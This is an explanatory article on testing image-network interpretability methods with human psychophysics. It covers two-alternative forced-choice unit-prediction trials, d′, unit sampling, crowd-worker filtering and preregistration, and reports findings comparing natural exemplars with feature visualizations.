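# Evaluating explanation methods with human psychophysics: experimental design, statistical power and limits

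## What does it mean to test an explanation by having people predict a unit?

An image-recognition network labels photographs using millions of learned numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each of its internal parts should do. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. One common approach is to explain a single internal component, or unit, with a set of pictures meant to show what it responds to. Researchers can test such an explanation with psychophysics, the branch of experimental psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on what they see or hear. They show people the pictures, then two new images, and ask which of the two activates the unit more. If the pictures carry usable information, people should choose correctly more than half the time.

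### Units and the pictures that explain them

A unit is one measurable internal response of a network. Early experiments usually used convolutional networks, where a unit is typically a channel, which is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image to produce a grid of numbers. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) averaged this grid over all positions to get one number per image, the unit's activation. They measured it before the network set negative values to zero, so an activation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

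Researchers commonly use two kinds of image to explain a unit. A natural exemplar is a real dataset image that activates the unit strongly. Researchers find these by running the whole dataset through the network and selecting the images with the highest activations. A feature visualization is a synthetic image, made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without further constraints, this procedure produces high-frequency static that activates the unit strongly but has no recognizable content. To get a recognizable image, researchers penalise fine-grained noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image a little between steps.

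*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, demonstrates these techniques on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. For unit 143 in a middle layer, plain optimization produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, from which a viewer might infer that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several visualizations at once, with an added term that pushed the images to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture became the better guess. Real images from the dataset were broadly consistent with this. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit, but a viewer who had settled on "dog heads" would have predicted that it wouldn't.

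Unit 55 in a later layer was harder to describe because its visualizations showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong things to explain. One response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that researchers train to rewrite a network's activations as a larger set of features, with few active at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. An SAE feature outputs a number for every input, just as a channel does, so it also counts as a unit and people can test it in the same kind of way.

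### From looking to predicting

A feature visualization can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with the unit, because people chose the constraints that made it legible. This problem is central to a wider criticism in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which argues that an evocative picture makes viewers feel they understand the network whether or not the picture is faithful to it, and that picking examples by eye lets researchers find what they already expected. The paper borrows an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise, like television static. A method that computes the "optimal" input for this neuron may produce a flat grey square, which is the average of all such images but doesn't resemble any of them.

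Saliency maps are heat maps that mark which parts of an input supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's learned parameters and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network. They still looked right because people find edges salient. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict a network's answers to questions about images, showing them saliency maps did not help. Alqaraawi and colleagues later found only a weak benefit for new images.

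Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn their intuitions into falsifiable hypotheses, quantify their methods, and run controlled experiments with people whenever a method is meant to inform people. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is not falsifiable, since nobody has said what would count against it, but a researcher could test the narrower claim that removing these neurons will lower test accuracy.

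The sentence "these images show what unit 143 responds to" is close to the first kind. A unit-prediction experiment replaces it with a claim that the results can show to be false, such as that people who have studied these images will pick the more strongly activating of two new images more than half the time. This claim is still modest by Leavitt and Morcos's standard, because their strong hypotheses concern what a unit causes in the rest of the network, and a person's guess about an activation doesn't test that. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to their standard and says that hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work are weakly to moderately falsifiable more often than those in other work. It argues that a properly falsifiable claim about a fault in a network would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success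 or failure. Prediction experiments have a clear criterion, but it applies to a claim about how well people can predict activations.

The task itself comes from an earlier proposal. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. At one end, domain experts do their actual work with the explanation in hand, for instance doctors making diagnoses. At the other, a formula stands in for people altogether. Between the two they placed simplified tasks for ordinary participants, including these:

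- In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In counterfactual simulation, a person receives an explanation, an input and the output, and must say what to change in the input to get a different output.

Borowski and colleagues applied forward simulation to units inside the network, so participants predict a unit's response instead of the model's output. In a counterfactual version for unit 143, participants might have to say what to change about the spoon so that the unit stops responding. That task would be harder and arguably more revealing, but the experiments described here use forward simulation.

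The term "forced choice" can refer to two different tasks. In "binary forced choice", one of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim list, people see two explanations and choose the better one. In the unit-prediction experiments, people choose between two images, only one of which is correct.

### Units, decisions and ratings

Predicting a unit's activation differs from predicting the whole model's decision. According to Borowski and colleagues, all earlier studies of explanations with human participants concerned final decisions, and theirs was the first to ask about intermediate activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, make the same distinction by purpose. Much interpretability work explains particular decisions to a system's users, whereas theirs concerns the internal processing itself. Results from one task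 do not automatically carry over to the other. The poor results for saliency maps do not imply that feature visualizations fail, since the two methods are used to answer different questions. Similarly, a person who can predict unit 143 cannot tell from that alone whether GoogLeNet will classify the spoon as a dog, because the classification also depends on many other units and on how the network combines them.

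Rating an explanation differs from using it to predict a unit's activations, because a rating has no correct answer to compare it with. Before the main task, Borowski and colleagues showed participants synthetic images of three units alongside natural images that activated the same units, and had them move a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). Individual ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. Yet the same participants, given synthetic images of this type in the main task, predicted activations well above chance. A researcher with only the slider data might have concluded that the images gave people very little information. Leavitt and Morcos worry about the opposite error, where people like a picture that gives them no information. Ratings alone cannot distinguish these cases.

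### What psychophysics adds

When psychophysicists ask people whether they perceived a faint light or a quiet tone, some say "yes" on slight evidence and others need more. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives an example from fingerprint comparison, in which experts leaned towards answering "different" and novices towards "same". The share of correct answers then reflects this bias as well as the ability to tell prints apart. The same problem would arise if an experimenter showed people one image and asked, "Does this activate the unit strongly?"

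The two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC, largely avoids the problem. In each trial, the participant must pick one of two options, exactly one of which is correct. In a unit-prediction trial, the participant sees reference images, which are the explanation, and two query images, one of which activates the unit much more than the other. The participant never answers "yes" or "no", so caution about saying "yes" can't affect the score. A participant who learns nothing from the reference images and has no other clue will be right half the time, so the experimenter knows the chance level before collecting any data.

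The experimenter also controls the stimuli and can show the same query images with different explanations or with none. The right answer is known because the network has already computed both activations. Each answer carries little information, so the experimenter needs many trials. Someone who guesses on 10 trials will get 8 or more right about 5% of the time, but scoring 80% by guessing over 100 trials is practically impossible.

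### Reading the scores

The basic measure is the proportion of correct answers. Zimmermann and colleagues call this a unit's interpretability score, and they average it over a model's sampled units to score the model. In the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues, participants scored 92 ± 2% with natural exemplars as reference images and 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations.

The "±" that Borowski and colleagues report denotes two standard errors. A standard error estimates how much an average would vary from one sample of participants or trials to another. For n independent answers with proportion correct p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so 82 right answers out of 100 have a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. Borowski and colleagues instead computed one average per participant and divided the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of participants. With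 ten participants, ±4 means a standard error of 2 points and a standard deviation between people of roughly 6.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that would capture the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. It extends approximately two standard errors on either side of the measured average, although with only ten people it should be somewhat wider. Zimmermann and colleagues computed theirs by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the collected data with replacement, recomputing the average each time, and measuring how much the averages vary. They warn that these intervals describe uncertainty about the average and not the variation in the data, so a model may have a narrow interval around 80% and still contain units that people cannot predict at all.

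A significance test computes a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. To compare the two kinds of reference image, Borowski and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the participants' differences between the two conditions by absolute size, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. If the kind of image made no difference, each participant would be equally likely to do better in either condition. If ten participants all did better in the same condition, the p-value would be 2/1024, or about 0.002. A small p-value is evidence of a difference but does not measure its size, and a large p-value does not show that the difference is zero.

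### Sensitivity, or d′

Proportion correct cannot exceed 100%, and a ten-point gain near the top represents more improvement than a ten-point gain near the middle. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, corrects for this with a measure called d′ ("d-prime").

Imagine that each query image gives the participant some amount of internal evidence that it is the strongly activating one. The evidence is noisy and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, whichever image it comes from. For the correct image the average is higher, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. The participant picks whichever image gives more evidence. The difference between two such noisy quantities has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the probability that it comes out positive, and the answer is right, is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal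 distribution. Turning this around gives

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct),

where z is the inverse of Φ. At 50% correct, z is 0 and so is d′. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct, the same figure that *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* gives for an observer without bias.

For feature visualizations, z(0.82) is about 0.915, and multiplying by 1.414 gives a d′ of about 1.3. For natural exemplars, z(0.92) is about 1.405, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. This ten-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a difference of 0.7 in d′, while an increase from 50% to 60% would correspond to only 0.36. Both d′ values are calculated from group average accuracy. Because the formula is not linear, they will differ a little from the averages of d′ values calculated for each participant.

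The simple formula for d′ assumes that the participant has no preference for one position on the screen. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes a series of studies that found several types of bias even in 2AFC tasks. Suppose someone is right on 92% of trials when the correct image is on top and on 66% when it is at the bottom. The average is 79%, which gives a d′ of 1.1 under the simple formula. Pallier's *computing discriminability a d and bias with r* implements a more general formula from a standard textbook, (z(hits) − z(false alarms))/√2. Here a hit is choosing "top" when that is right, and a false alarm is choosing "top" when it is wrong, so the rates are 92% and 34%. This gives a d′ of 1.3, so the simple formula underestimated how well this person could tell the images apart. Without any preference, the false-alarm rate is one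 minus the hit rate, and the two formulas give the same result.

d′ is different from Cohen's d, which also appears in this literature. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores, for instance the scores of different units. If two explanation methods average 82% and 92%, and scores vary between units with a standard deviation of 10 points, Cohen's d is 1. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 0.5. The averages convert to d′ values of 1.3 and 2.0 in both cases, because d′ measures how well people tell two images apart, regardless of how much scores vary between units.

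## How is a unit-prediction experiment designed?

Borowski and colleagues designed the trial that later unit-prediction experiments have adapted. They wanted an upper bound on how much reference images can help, so they made the task as easy as they could and took query images from the two extremes of each unit's activations. A low score in such a trial is strong evidence against an explanation, but a high score is weaker evidence in its favor, because people may do worse when the query images are less extreme.

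### Building one trial

For each unit, Borowski and colleagues prepared the images in five steps:

1. They took the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, cropped each one to 224 × 224 pixels and recorded how strongly it activated the unit in GoogLeNet.
2. They ranked the photographs by activation and kept the 200 highest and the 200 lowest.
3. They divided each group of 200 into ten bins of 20 by rank, so that one bin held the 20 most extreme images, the next bin held the following 20, and so on.
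4. They shuffled each bin and dealt its images into 20 sets, one image per set. Each set then contained ten images from the top of the ranking and ten from the bottom.
5. Within each set, one image from the top and one from the bottom became the query images. The other nine from each end became the reference images, so no image in a set served as both.

The bins keep the sets comparable. If the first participant had received the ten most activating images and the next participant the following ten, the first would have had slightly more extreme examples. With one image from every bin, all sets cover the same range. Using 20 sets also keeps a unit's score from depending on a single pair of query images, which might be unusually easy or hard.

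Borowski and colleagues found a bug in this procedure after the experiments. They had used only 110 images from each end and had drawn the strongly activating query image from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the top 20. The weakly activating query image still came from the 20 lowest. The bug probably made little difference, because the activations of the selected photographs varied so little that the error bars were invisible when plotted.

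Zimmermann and colleagues used much the same procedure in their 2023 comparison of nine models, but took images from ImageNet's far larger training set. They used the most extreme images as references and drew the query images from the next most extreme. For each unit, they used ten different trials and collected three responses to each trial.

The screen shows the nine minimally activating references on one side, the nine maximally activating ones on the other, and the two query images between them. Each query image has the numbers 1 to 3 beside it, and the participant clicks one of these six numbers to indicate both their choice and their confidence in it. The computer also records reaction time, although Borowski and colleagues set no time limit. Confidence and speed can distinguish two explanations when accuracy is near 100% for both.

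The number of references came from pilot experiments, in which participants preferred nine to four. Several participants said they used the minimally activating references to rule out an option. If one query image clearly resembled these references, they chose the other. A correct answer may therefore show that someone has recognized what drives the unit's activation down, without knowing what drives it up. The network later sets negative activations to zero, so participants could use differences that the network discards. Later experiments compared conditions with and without the minimal references, and people tended to do better with them.

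When the references are feature visualizations, the researcher must also decide how far to optimize them. Borowski and colleagues used synthetic images that activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. They tried stopping the optimization once the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed almost nothing recognizable, so they kept the more strongly activating ones. Settings tuned for GoogLeNet don't suit other networks, so when Zimmermann and colleagues compared several models in 2023, they adjusted the settings for each unit separately. They looked for the strongest push towards diversity that still produced images that activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They found no generally accepted feature visualization method for vision transformers, a newer type of network, and tested those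 models with natural exemplars only.

### Choosing the units

Researchers often publish feature visualizations of units they selected because the images looked clear. Testing only such units might make the method look better than it is. In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested 36 randomly chosen units, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of GoogLeNet's nine main building blocks. They added nine hand-picked units, seven of them from a collection that Olah and colleagues had identified as interpretable.

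Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for natural exemplars (p = 0.59) or feature visualizations (p = 0.18) separately, but it was significant in an analysis that combined the two (p = 0.035). Hand-picking may therefore help a little, though nine units are too few to say how much. A random sample is still safer for claims about a whole network, but it includes units that nobody can make sense of. These make the scores vary more, so the researcher needs more units for a precise average.

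Units can also be drawn at random in different ways. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so giving every unit the same chance would yield mostly late units. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer, with equal chances for all eligible layers, and then a unit within it. They drew 84 units per model, a number based on a power calculation.

Sampling units directly and drawing a layer first produce averages with different meanings. Suppose a network has one early layer with 64 units, on which people score 70%, and one late layer with 512 units, on which they score 85%. The average over all units is about 83%. If researchers draw a layer at random and then a unit within it, both layers have equal weight and the expected average is 77.5%. Both figures are correct, but 83% describes a typical unit and 77.5% a typical layer. Researchers who sample layers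 first can still estimate the average over all units by weighting each layer's score by its number of units.

The eligible layers also varied between models. Zimmermann and colleagues skipped the very first convolutional layers, since people can inspect those filters directly. They sampled from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of certain larger blocks for most convolutional networks. They used only the last layers of each block for GoogLeNet, to match earlier work, and only one type of layer for vision transformers. These choices could partly explain a difference between two models' scores.

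### Who sees which images

In a within-participant design, each person completes every condition, for example some trials with natural exemplars and some with feature visualizations. Each participant is compared with themselves, so differences in overall ability between people don't distort the difference between conditions. This is why Borowski and colleagues could run their first experiment with ten people.

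People may improve with practice or get tired, so Borowski and colleagues alternated blocks of natural and synthetic references and varied which came first. They also tested the same units in every condition, and a participant who had already seen a pair of query images might have remembered the answer. They therefore showed each participant query images from a different set in each condition. This prevented participants from relying on memory but added variability, because one condition might by chance have easier images for a particular person.

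*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) used a between-participant design, in which each person sees only one kind of reference image. Participants compared two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and judged which copy activated the unit more. This design allowed all five conditions to use identical query images, and it lets other researchers add a new visualization method without repeating the old conditions. However, it needed a larger sample, with 50 participants in each condition, because differences between people add noise to the comparison.

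### The no-reference control

Both experiments included a condition that showed the query images with no references, to test whether people can find the answer without an explanation. For example, strongly activating images may tend to have a large, clear object in the middle, in which case someone could score above 50% while learning nothing from the references.

Borowski and colleagues found that participants without references performed close to chance, so the query images alone revealed little about the correct answer. In the task with covered patches, however, participants without references still scored 60%, so comparing the other conditions with 50% would have overstated the explanations' benefit. The 2023 comparison of nine models had no condition without references and used 50% as its baseline. This is probably reasonable for GoogLeNet, which Borowski and colleagues had already tested,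 but less certain for the other eight.

The control took up 45 of each participant's 135 main trials in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, not counting repeats. It also makes attention checks harder to set, since a trial without references usually has no obvious answer. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues let people in this condition continue without a perfect score on the practice trials, and they made its catch trials by taking one of the query images from a different unit. Participants in the control therefore passed a slightly different screening from those in the other conditions.

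### Feedback

After every trial, Borowski and colleagues told participants which image was correct. Most participants said they had changed their strategy during the experiment, and lay participants in particular found the feedback helpful for learning new strategies. Feedback therefore suits an experiment that aims for the best possible performance.

However, feedback also makes the score harder to interpret, because people may learn things from it that they didn't learn from the references. For instance, they could learn that colour is often a better guide than shape. The 2021 study gave feedback only during practice, so this kind of learning affected its main trials less. The 2023 study returned to feedback on every trial. Scores from the two approaches are not directly comparable, and none of these studies varied feedback to measure its effect.

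### Experts or lay people

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues compared ten experts, all of whom knew convolutional networks, with 13 lay people who saw the same images. They found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44), although they had expected the experts to read feature visualizations better. Natural exemplars helped both groups more than feature visualizations did.

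With only 23 participants, this experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for experts. Some further evidence comes from the 2021 study, in which the two first authors completed all the trials themselves. They scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than crowd workers, even though they had designed the task and had seen the images several times. It makes sense that expertise would matter little in a task that mostly requires comparing pictures. Experts might still have a large advantage at other tasks, such as describing what a unit responds to or working out how it contributes to a classification.

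### Laboratory or crowdsourcing

Borowski and colleagues ran their experiments in a darkened room, with a chin rest that held each participant 60 cm from the screen. The first author explained the task to each person and made sure they understood it. This setup gives the researcher close control, but only a few people can take part.

Later experiments recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete short tasks for pay. Before relying on it, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the laboratory experiment online, with 130 participants in each of two conditions. Participants scored 84 ± 3% with natural exemplars and 65 ± 3% with feature visualizations. Natural exemplars again produced higher scores, but the gap between the conditions was about twice as large as in the laboratory, so the result does not justify the researchers' suggestion that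 the environment has no influence on the outcome. The setting may not have caused the wider gap, because the online version also used fewer trials and a between-participant design. The replication supports using crowd workers to find out which explanation is better, but it gives less reason to compare online scores directly with laboratory scores.

Crowdsourcing made much larger studies affordable. The 2023 study collected more than 130,000 responses for around 12,000 US dollars, including the website's fees.

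### What to tell participants

Lay participants would need a lesson on neural networks to answer the question "Which image produces a higher activation in this channel?" Borowski and colleagues instead told them that the maximally activating images were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which query image would also be a favorite. In 2021, the instructions described images that a machine "favored".

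This wording is easy to understand and doesn't specify what to look for. A participant might still take "favorite" to imply a preference for certain objects, like a person's preference for dogs over cats, and pay less attention to textures or colours. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) avoided implying a preference by asking which set of reference images fitted the query image better. They also gave no advice on strategy, such as attending to shapes, because it could have biased the answers. However, the neutral question turns the task into visual matching, which people can do without forming any idea of what the unit responds to.

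### Filtering out careless participants

Crowd workers complete the task unsupervised, and some click at random to finish quickly. Suppose attentive participants would score 80% with one explanation and 70% with another, but one participant in ten guesses throughout and scores 50%. The averages become 77% and 68%, so guessing lowers both scores and shrinks the difference between them from 10 percentage points to 9.

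In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues began by restricting who could take part. Workers had to be in the USA, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. They also needed at least 2,000 approved tasks on the website and an approval rate of at least 99%. Everyone completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials that had obvious answers. The researchers then applied a set of limits, most of which had counterparts in the 2021 study:

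| Check | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 (with references) | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get all practice trials right | at most 5 | at most 3 |
| Catch trials | at least 2 of 3 right | at least 4 of 5 right |
| Position of the chosen image | each side at least once | same position in at most 90% of trials |
| Time on the instructions | at least 20 seconds | at least 15 seconds |
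| Time on the whole task | 90 to 900 seconds | 135 to 2,500 seconds |

The limit of three practice attempts comes from the 2023 paper's appendix, while its main text puts the limit at two.

No single check is very strong. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three catch trials right, and about a 19% chance of getting at least four of five right. The position limit catches people who keep clicking the same image but not people who click at random. Practice trials help more, since a guesser will get five out of five right in only one attempt in 32. The upper time limit is instead meant to remove people who probably left in the middle of the task.

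Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 (57%) passed every check. The researchers rejected 10,570 only because a technical fault had let some workers take part more than once, rather than for carelessness. They rejected the remaining 46,740, about 35% of the total, for other reasons. By contrast, participants in Borowski and colleagues' first laboratory experiment missed two of 180 catch trials, and the researchers excluded nobody.

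Strict filtering narrows the group of people to whom the results apply. The 2023 scores describe experienced workers in six countries who learned the task within a few attempts and stayed attentive. An attentive person who is bad at matching these images could fail the practice trials and be excluded from the data, which would raise the average. This is acceptable for estimating an upper bound on how useful an explanation can be, but the scores don't represent how the general public would perform.

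Filtering can also distort a comparison if one condition loses more people than another. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but removing participants can undo this. Zimmermann and colleagues kept recruiting until 63 workers had passed in every condition, so the final numbers would be equal even if the rejection rates were very different. They published the rejected responses as well as the accepted ones, which lets other researchers check the rates or repeat the analysis with different limits.

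Exclusion was unequal in a study of a different task. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, asked people which attributes a classifier used to tell two kinds of cartoon animal apart. They collected 80 completed responses for each of three explanations and excluded people whose written answers showed little effort or a serious misunderstanding. This left 71 people who had seen a simple grid of images sorted by the model's output, 62 who had seen counterfactual images, and 59 who had seen automatically discovered concepts. They excluded 11% of people for the grid but 26% for the concepts, perhaps because the concepts were more confusing. If the excluded people would have scored poorly, removing them favoured the two more elaborate methods, so exclusion can't easily explain why neither method did significantly better overall than the grid.

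### Deciding in advance

These choices let a researcher influence the result, even unintentionally. Someone who has seen the data could require three correct catch trials instead of four, drop a unit that looks odd, or try several statistical tests and report the one with the lowest p-value. Preregistration limits this freedom because the researcher publishes a dated plan before collecting data, and readers can compare the plan with the final paper.

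Sixt and colleagues preregistered both of their studies and printed the full plans in their appendix. For the main study, they committed themselves to the following:

- **Hypotheses:** people would be less accurate with concepts than with the simple grid, and more accurate with counterfactual images than with the grid.
- **Outcome:** the percentage of five questions that each participant answered correctly, with the correct answers listed in the plan.
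- **Sample:** 240 participants, 80 per condition, without reusing the 50 responses from their first study.
- **Exclusions:** among others, people who failed a comprehension test twice, skipped part of a video, or answered the main questions in under 30 seconds.
- **Analysis:** a test of whether the scores followed a normal distribution, and the exact tests to use in either case.

The automatic rules removed 145 respondents from the main study, and the researchers replaced each of them until they had 240 complete responses. The plan allowed further exclusions only if the written answers revealed a serious misunderstanding. The researchers excluded 48 people for this reason, a fifth of the sample. Two annotators judged the answers independently, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements by discussion. A rule that depends on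 human judgement can introduce bias even when it is in the plan. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding the condition from the annotators or by reporting the results with and without the exclusions.

Sixt and colleagues departed from their preregistered plans in two ways. For the first study, they had planned one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, but they reported two-sided tests. This change didn't favour them, because two-sided tests make a predicted difference harder to establish. In the main study, they also compared counterfactual images with the grid for each attribute separately. They stated that this analysis was not preregistered and corrected its p-values for the number of tests. It produced some of their more interesting results, including that counterfactual images helped people discover the role of the animal's colour. Readers can treat that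 finding as a promising result to confirm in a new study, and give more weight to the planned overall comparison.

A plan for a unit-prediction experiment should also specify which layers are eligible, how the researcher will draw units from them, and which ranks of images will supply the references and queries. It should fix the number of units, participants and responses per unit, and specify what will happen if a unit ends up with too few valid responses. It should set exclusion limits and rules for replacing excluded participants, as Zimmermann and colleagues did before collecting data in 2021. The plan should also state whether the main analysis will average over participants, as Borowski and colleagues did, or over units, as in the 2023 study, because this choice can determine whether the same responses give a wide or a narrow interval.

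## What have these experiments found?

Both natural exemplars and feature visualizations help people predict which of two photographs activates a unit more, but natural exemplars help more. Researchers first found this in 2020 in a single network, GoogLeNet, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found the same in six other networks. But in a 2021 experiment that used a different task with GoogLeNet, the two kinds of image helped about equally.

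### Natural exemplars and feature visualizations

Borowski and colleagues had included natural exemplars only as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants were more accurate with them in the first experiment (92% against 82%). On correct trials, participants also chose the highest confidence rating more often with natural exemplars and answered about 3.7 seconds faster, so their higher accuracy didn't come from taking more time.

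In the second experiment, 23 participants saw either one or nine maximally activating reference images, with or without the same number of minimally activating ones. With a single maximally activating image, they scored 73 ± 4% for natural exemplars and 64 ± 5% for feature visualizations (65% in the paper's abstract). With nine maximally and nine minimally activating images, they scored 91 ± 3% and 72 ± 4%. Participants scored higher with natural exemplars in all four arrangements, and the extra images raised scores by 18 percentage points for natural exemplars and 8 for feature visualizations.

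One possible reason is that a single photograph contains many things the unit might be responding to, and each additional photograph rules some of them out. Feature visualizations contain less irrelevant content, so adding more of them may rule out fewer possibilities.

The condition with nine images from each end repeated the first experiment's set-up on a mostly new set of units. The score for natural exemplars barely changed, but the score for feature visualizations fell from 82% to 72%. The choice of units may explain part of the drop, because the error bars reflect only differences between participants. In the online replication, the scores were 84% for natural exemplars and 65% for feature visualizations. The gap between the two kinds of image was 10 points in the first experiment and 19 points in both of the others. Since one of the 19-point gaps came from the laboratory, the wider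 gap online need not be due to the online setting.

The advantage also held across most of GoogLeNet's layers, though not for every unit. For one unit in the first experiment, four of the ten participants answered correctly with feature visualizations and nine with natural exemplars. For another unit, these numbers were reversed. These were the most extreme results among 45 units, and ten answers are too few to say much about either unit, but they suggest that the better explanation may depend on the unit.

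Borowski and colleagues looked through the images to see what made a unit easy or hard. In the easy cases, the references usually contrasted clear objects or shapes, such as dogs with humans or round forms with angular ones. In the hard cases, the references were very varied, showed nothing people have a name for, or gave conflicting hints. For example, one correct query image showed a frog whose eyes resembled shapes in the minimally activating references but whose earthy colours matched the maximally activating ones. Borowski and colleagues also admit that they often couldn't see how participants had found the right image.

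### The case for synthetic images

The query images in these experiments are photographs, so references that are also photographs might have an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualization saw its independence from natural images as a strength, because it supposedly lets the method capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, that precision should have helped participants, but they still did better with natural exemplars.

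This reply works for anyone who only wants to predict which photographs activate a unit, but a better argument for synthetic images is that they may isolate the cause of the activation. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) point out that the photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak, the claws or the blue sky in the background. An image optimized to activate the unit should contain feathers and little else.

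In the original task, a participant who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to birds will still choose the photograph of a bird and be right. They will choose wrongly only when the bird is not in the image that activates the unit more, for example when one image shows a feather duster and the other shows a close-up of a bird's head. Natural exemplars could therefore produce high scores while giving people the wrong idea of what drives the unit.

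The argument assumes that a feature visualization shows only the cause. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. The constraints that make these images legible may also change what they show, and knowing which inputs maximize a function is generally not enough to describe the function. They also pointed out that nobody had tested whether people can extract causal information from these images, and designed an experiment to test this.

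### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

The experiment relies on the idea that someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict what will happen when part of the image is hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues made each pair of query images from a single photograph:

1. They chose a photograph that strongly activated the unit.
2. They placed a square patch at every possible position on it and recorded the unit's activation each time. The patch covered 40% of the image's width and height, or 16% of its area, and had the average colour of the pixels beneath it.
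3. They kept the copy with the highest activation and the copy with the lowest.

Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more, and so judged which covered patch contributed less to its activation. If one patch hides a bird's head and the other hides its wing, someone who believes the unit responds to feathers should choose the copy with the visible wing, while someone who believes it responds to birds has no clear basis for choosing.

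The experiment used 18 GoogLeNet units, with ten photographs for each. Every participant saw one of five kinds of reference, and each condition had 50 crowd workers:

- nine feature visualizations;
- nine natural exemplars;
- a mixture of five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations;
- nine natural exemplars, blurred everywhere except in the region that mattered most to the unit;
- no references.

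Participants scored 60 ± 3% without references, 67 ± 4% with feature visualizations (68% in the abstract), and between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference. They scored significantly lower without references than with them, but the four kinds of reference did not differ significantly from one another. Simple rules that ignored the references came within a few points of these scores.

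The blurred images should have helped more than the others, since they showed people which part of each reference was important. They did not, which suggests that finding this part was not people's main difficulty. People may have struggled to find the same feature in the query image, or the patches may have been too crude. A large square can hide several features at once, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the important part.

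Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how well pairs of participants agreed. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), all average values were 0.40 or lower. People who saw ordinary photographs agreed with each other more than people who saw feature visualizations. They suggest that photographs are more familiar, so different people pick up the same information from them.

These results don't support the claim that feature visualizations are better at showing causes, although 50 people per condition may have been too few to reveal a modest advantage. They also don't show that natural exemplars are better in general, because their large lead in the original task disappeared here. Feature visualizations might contain some causal information that made up for their unfamiliarity, or the task may have been too hard for any references to help much, leaving little room for differences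 between them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Nine networks and the effect of scale

GoogLeNet was already old by the time of these experiments, and newer vision models were larger and trained on far more images. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues considered two reasons why the units of these newer models might be easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. Larger networks also have more units, so they might rely less on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units.

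The study compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Some were trained on about one million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million images from the web. The models included several convolutional designs, two vision transformers, and a version of the common network ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input. More than 1,900 crowd workers did the original task with two photographs.

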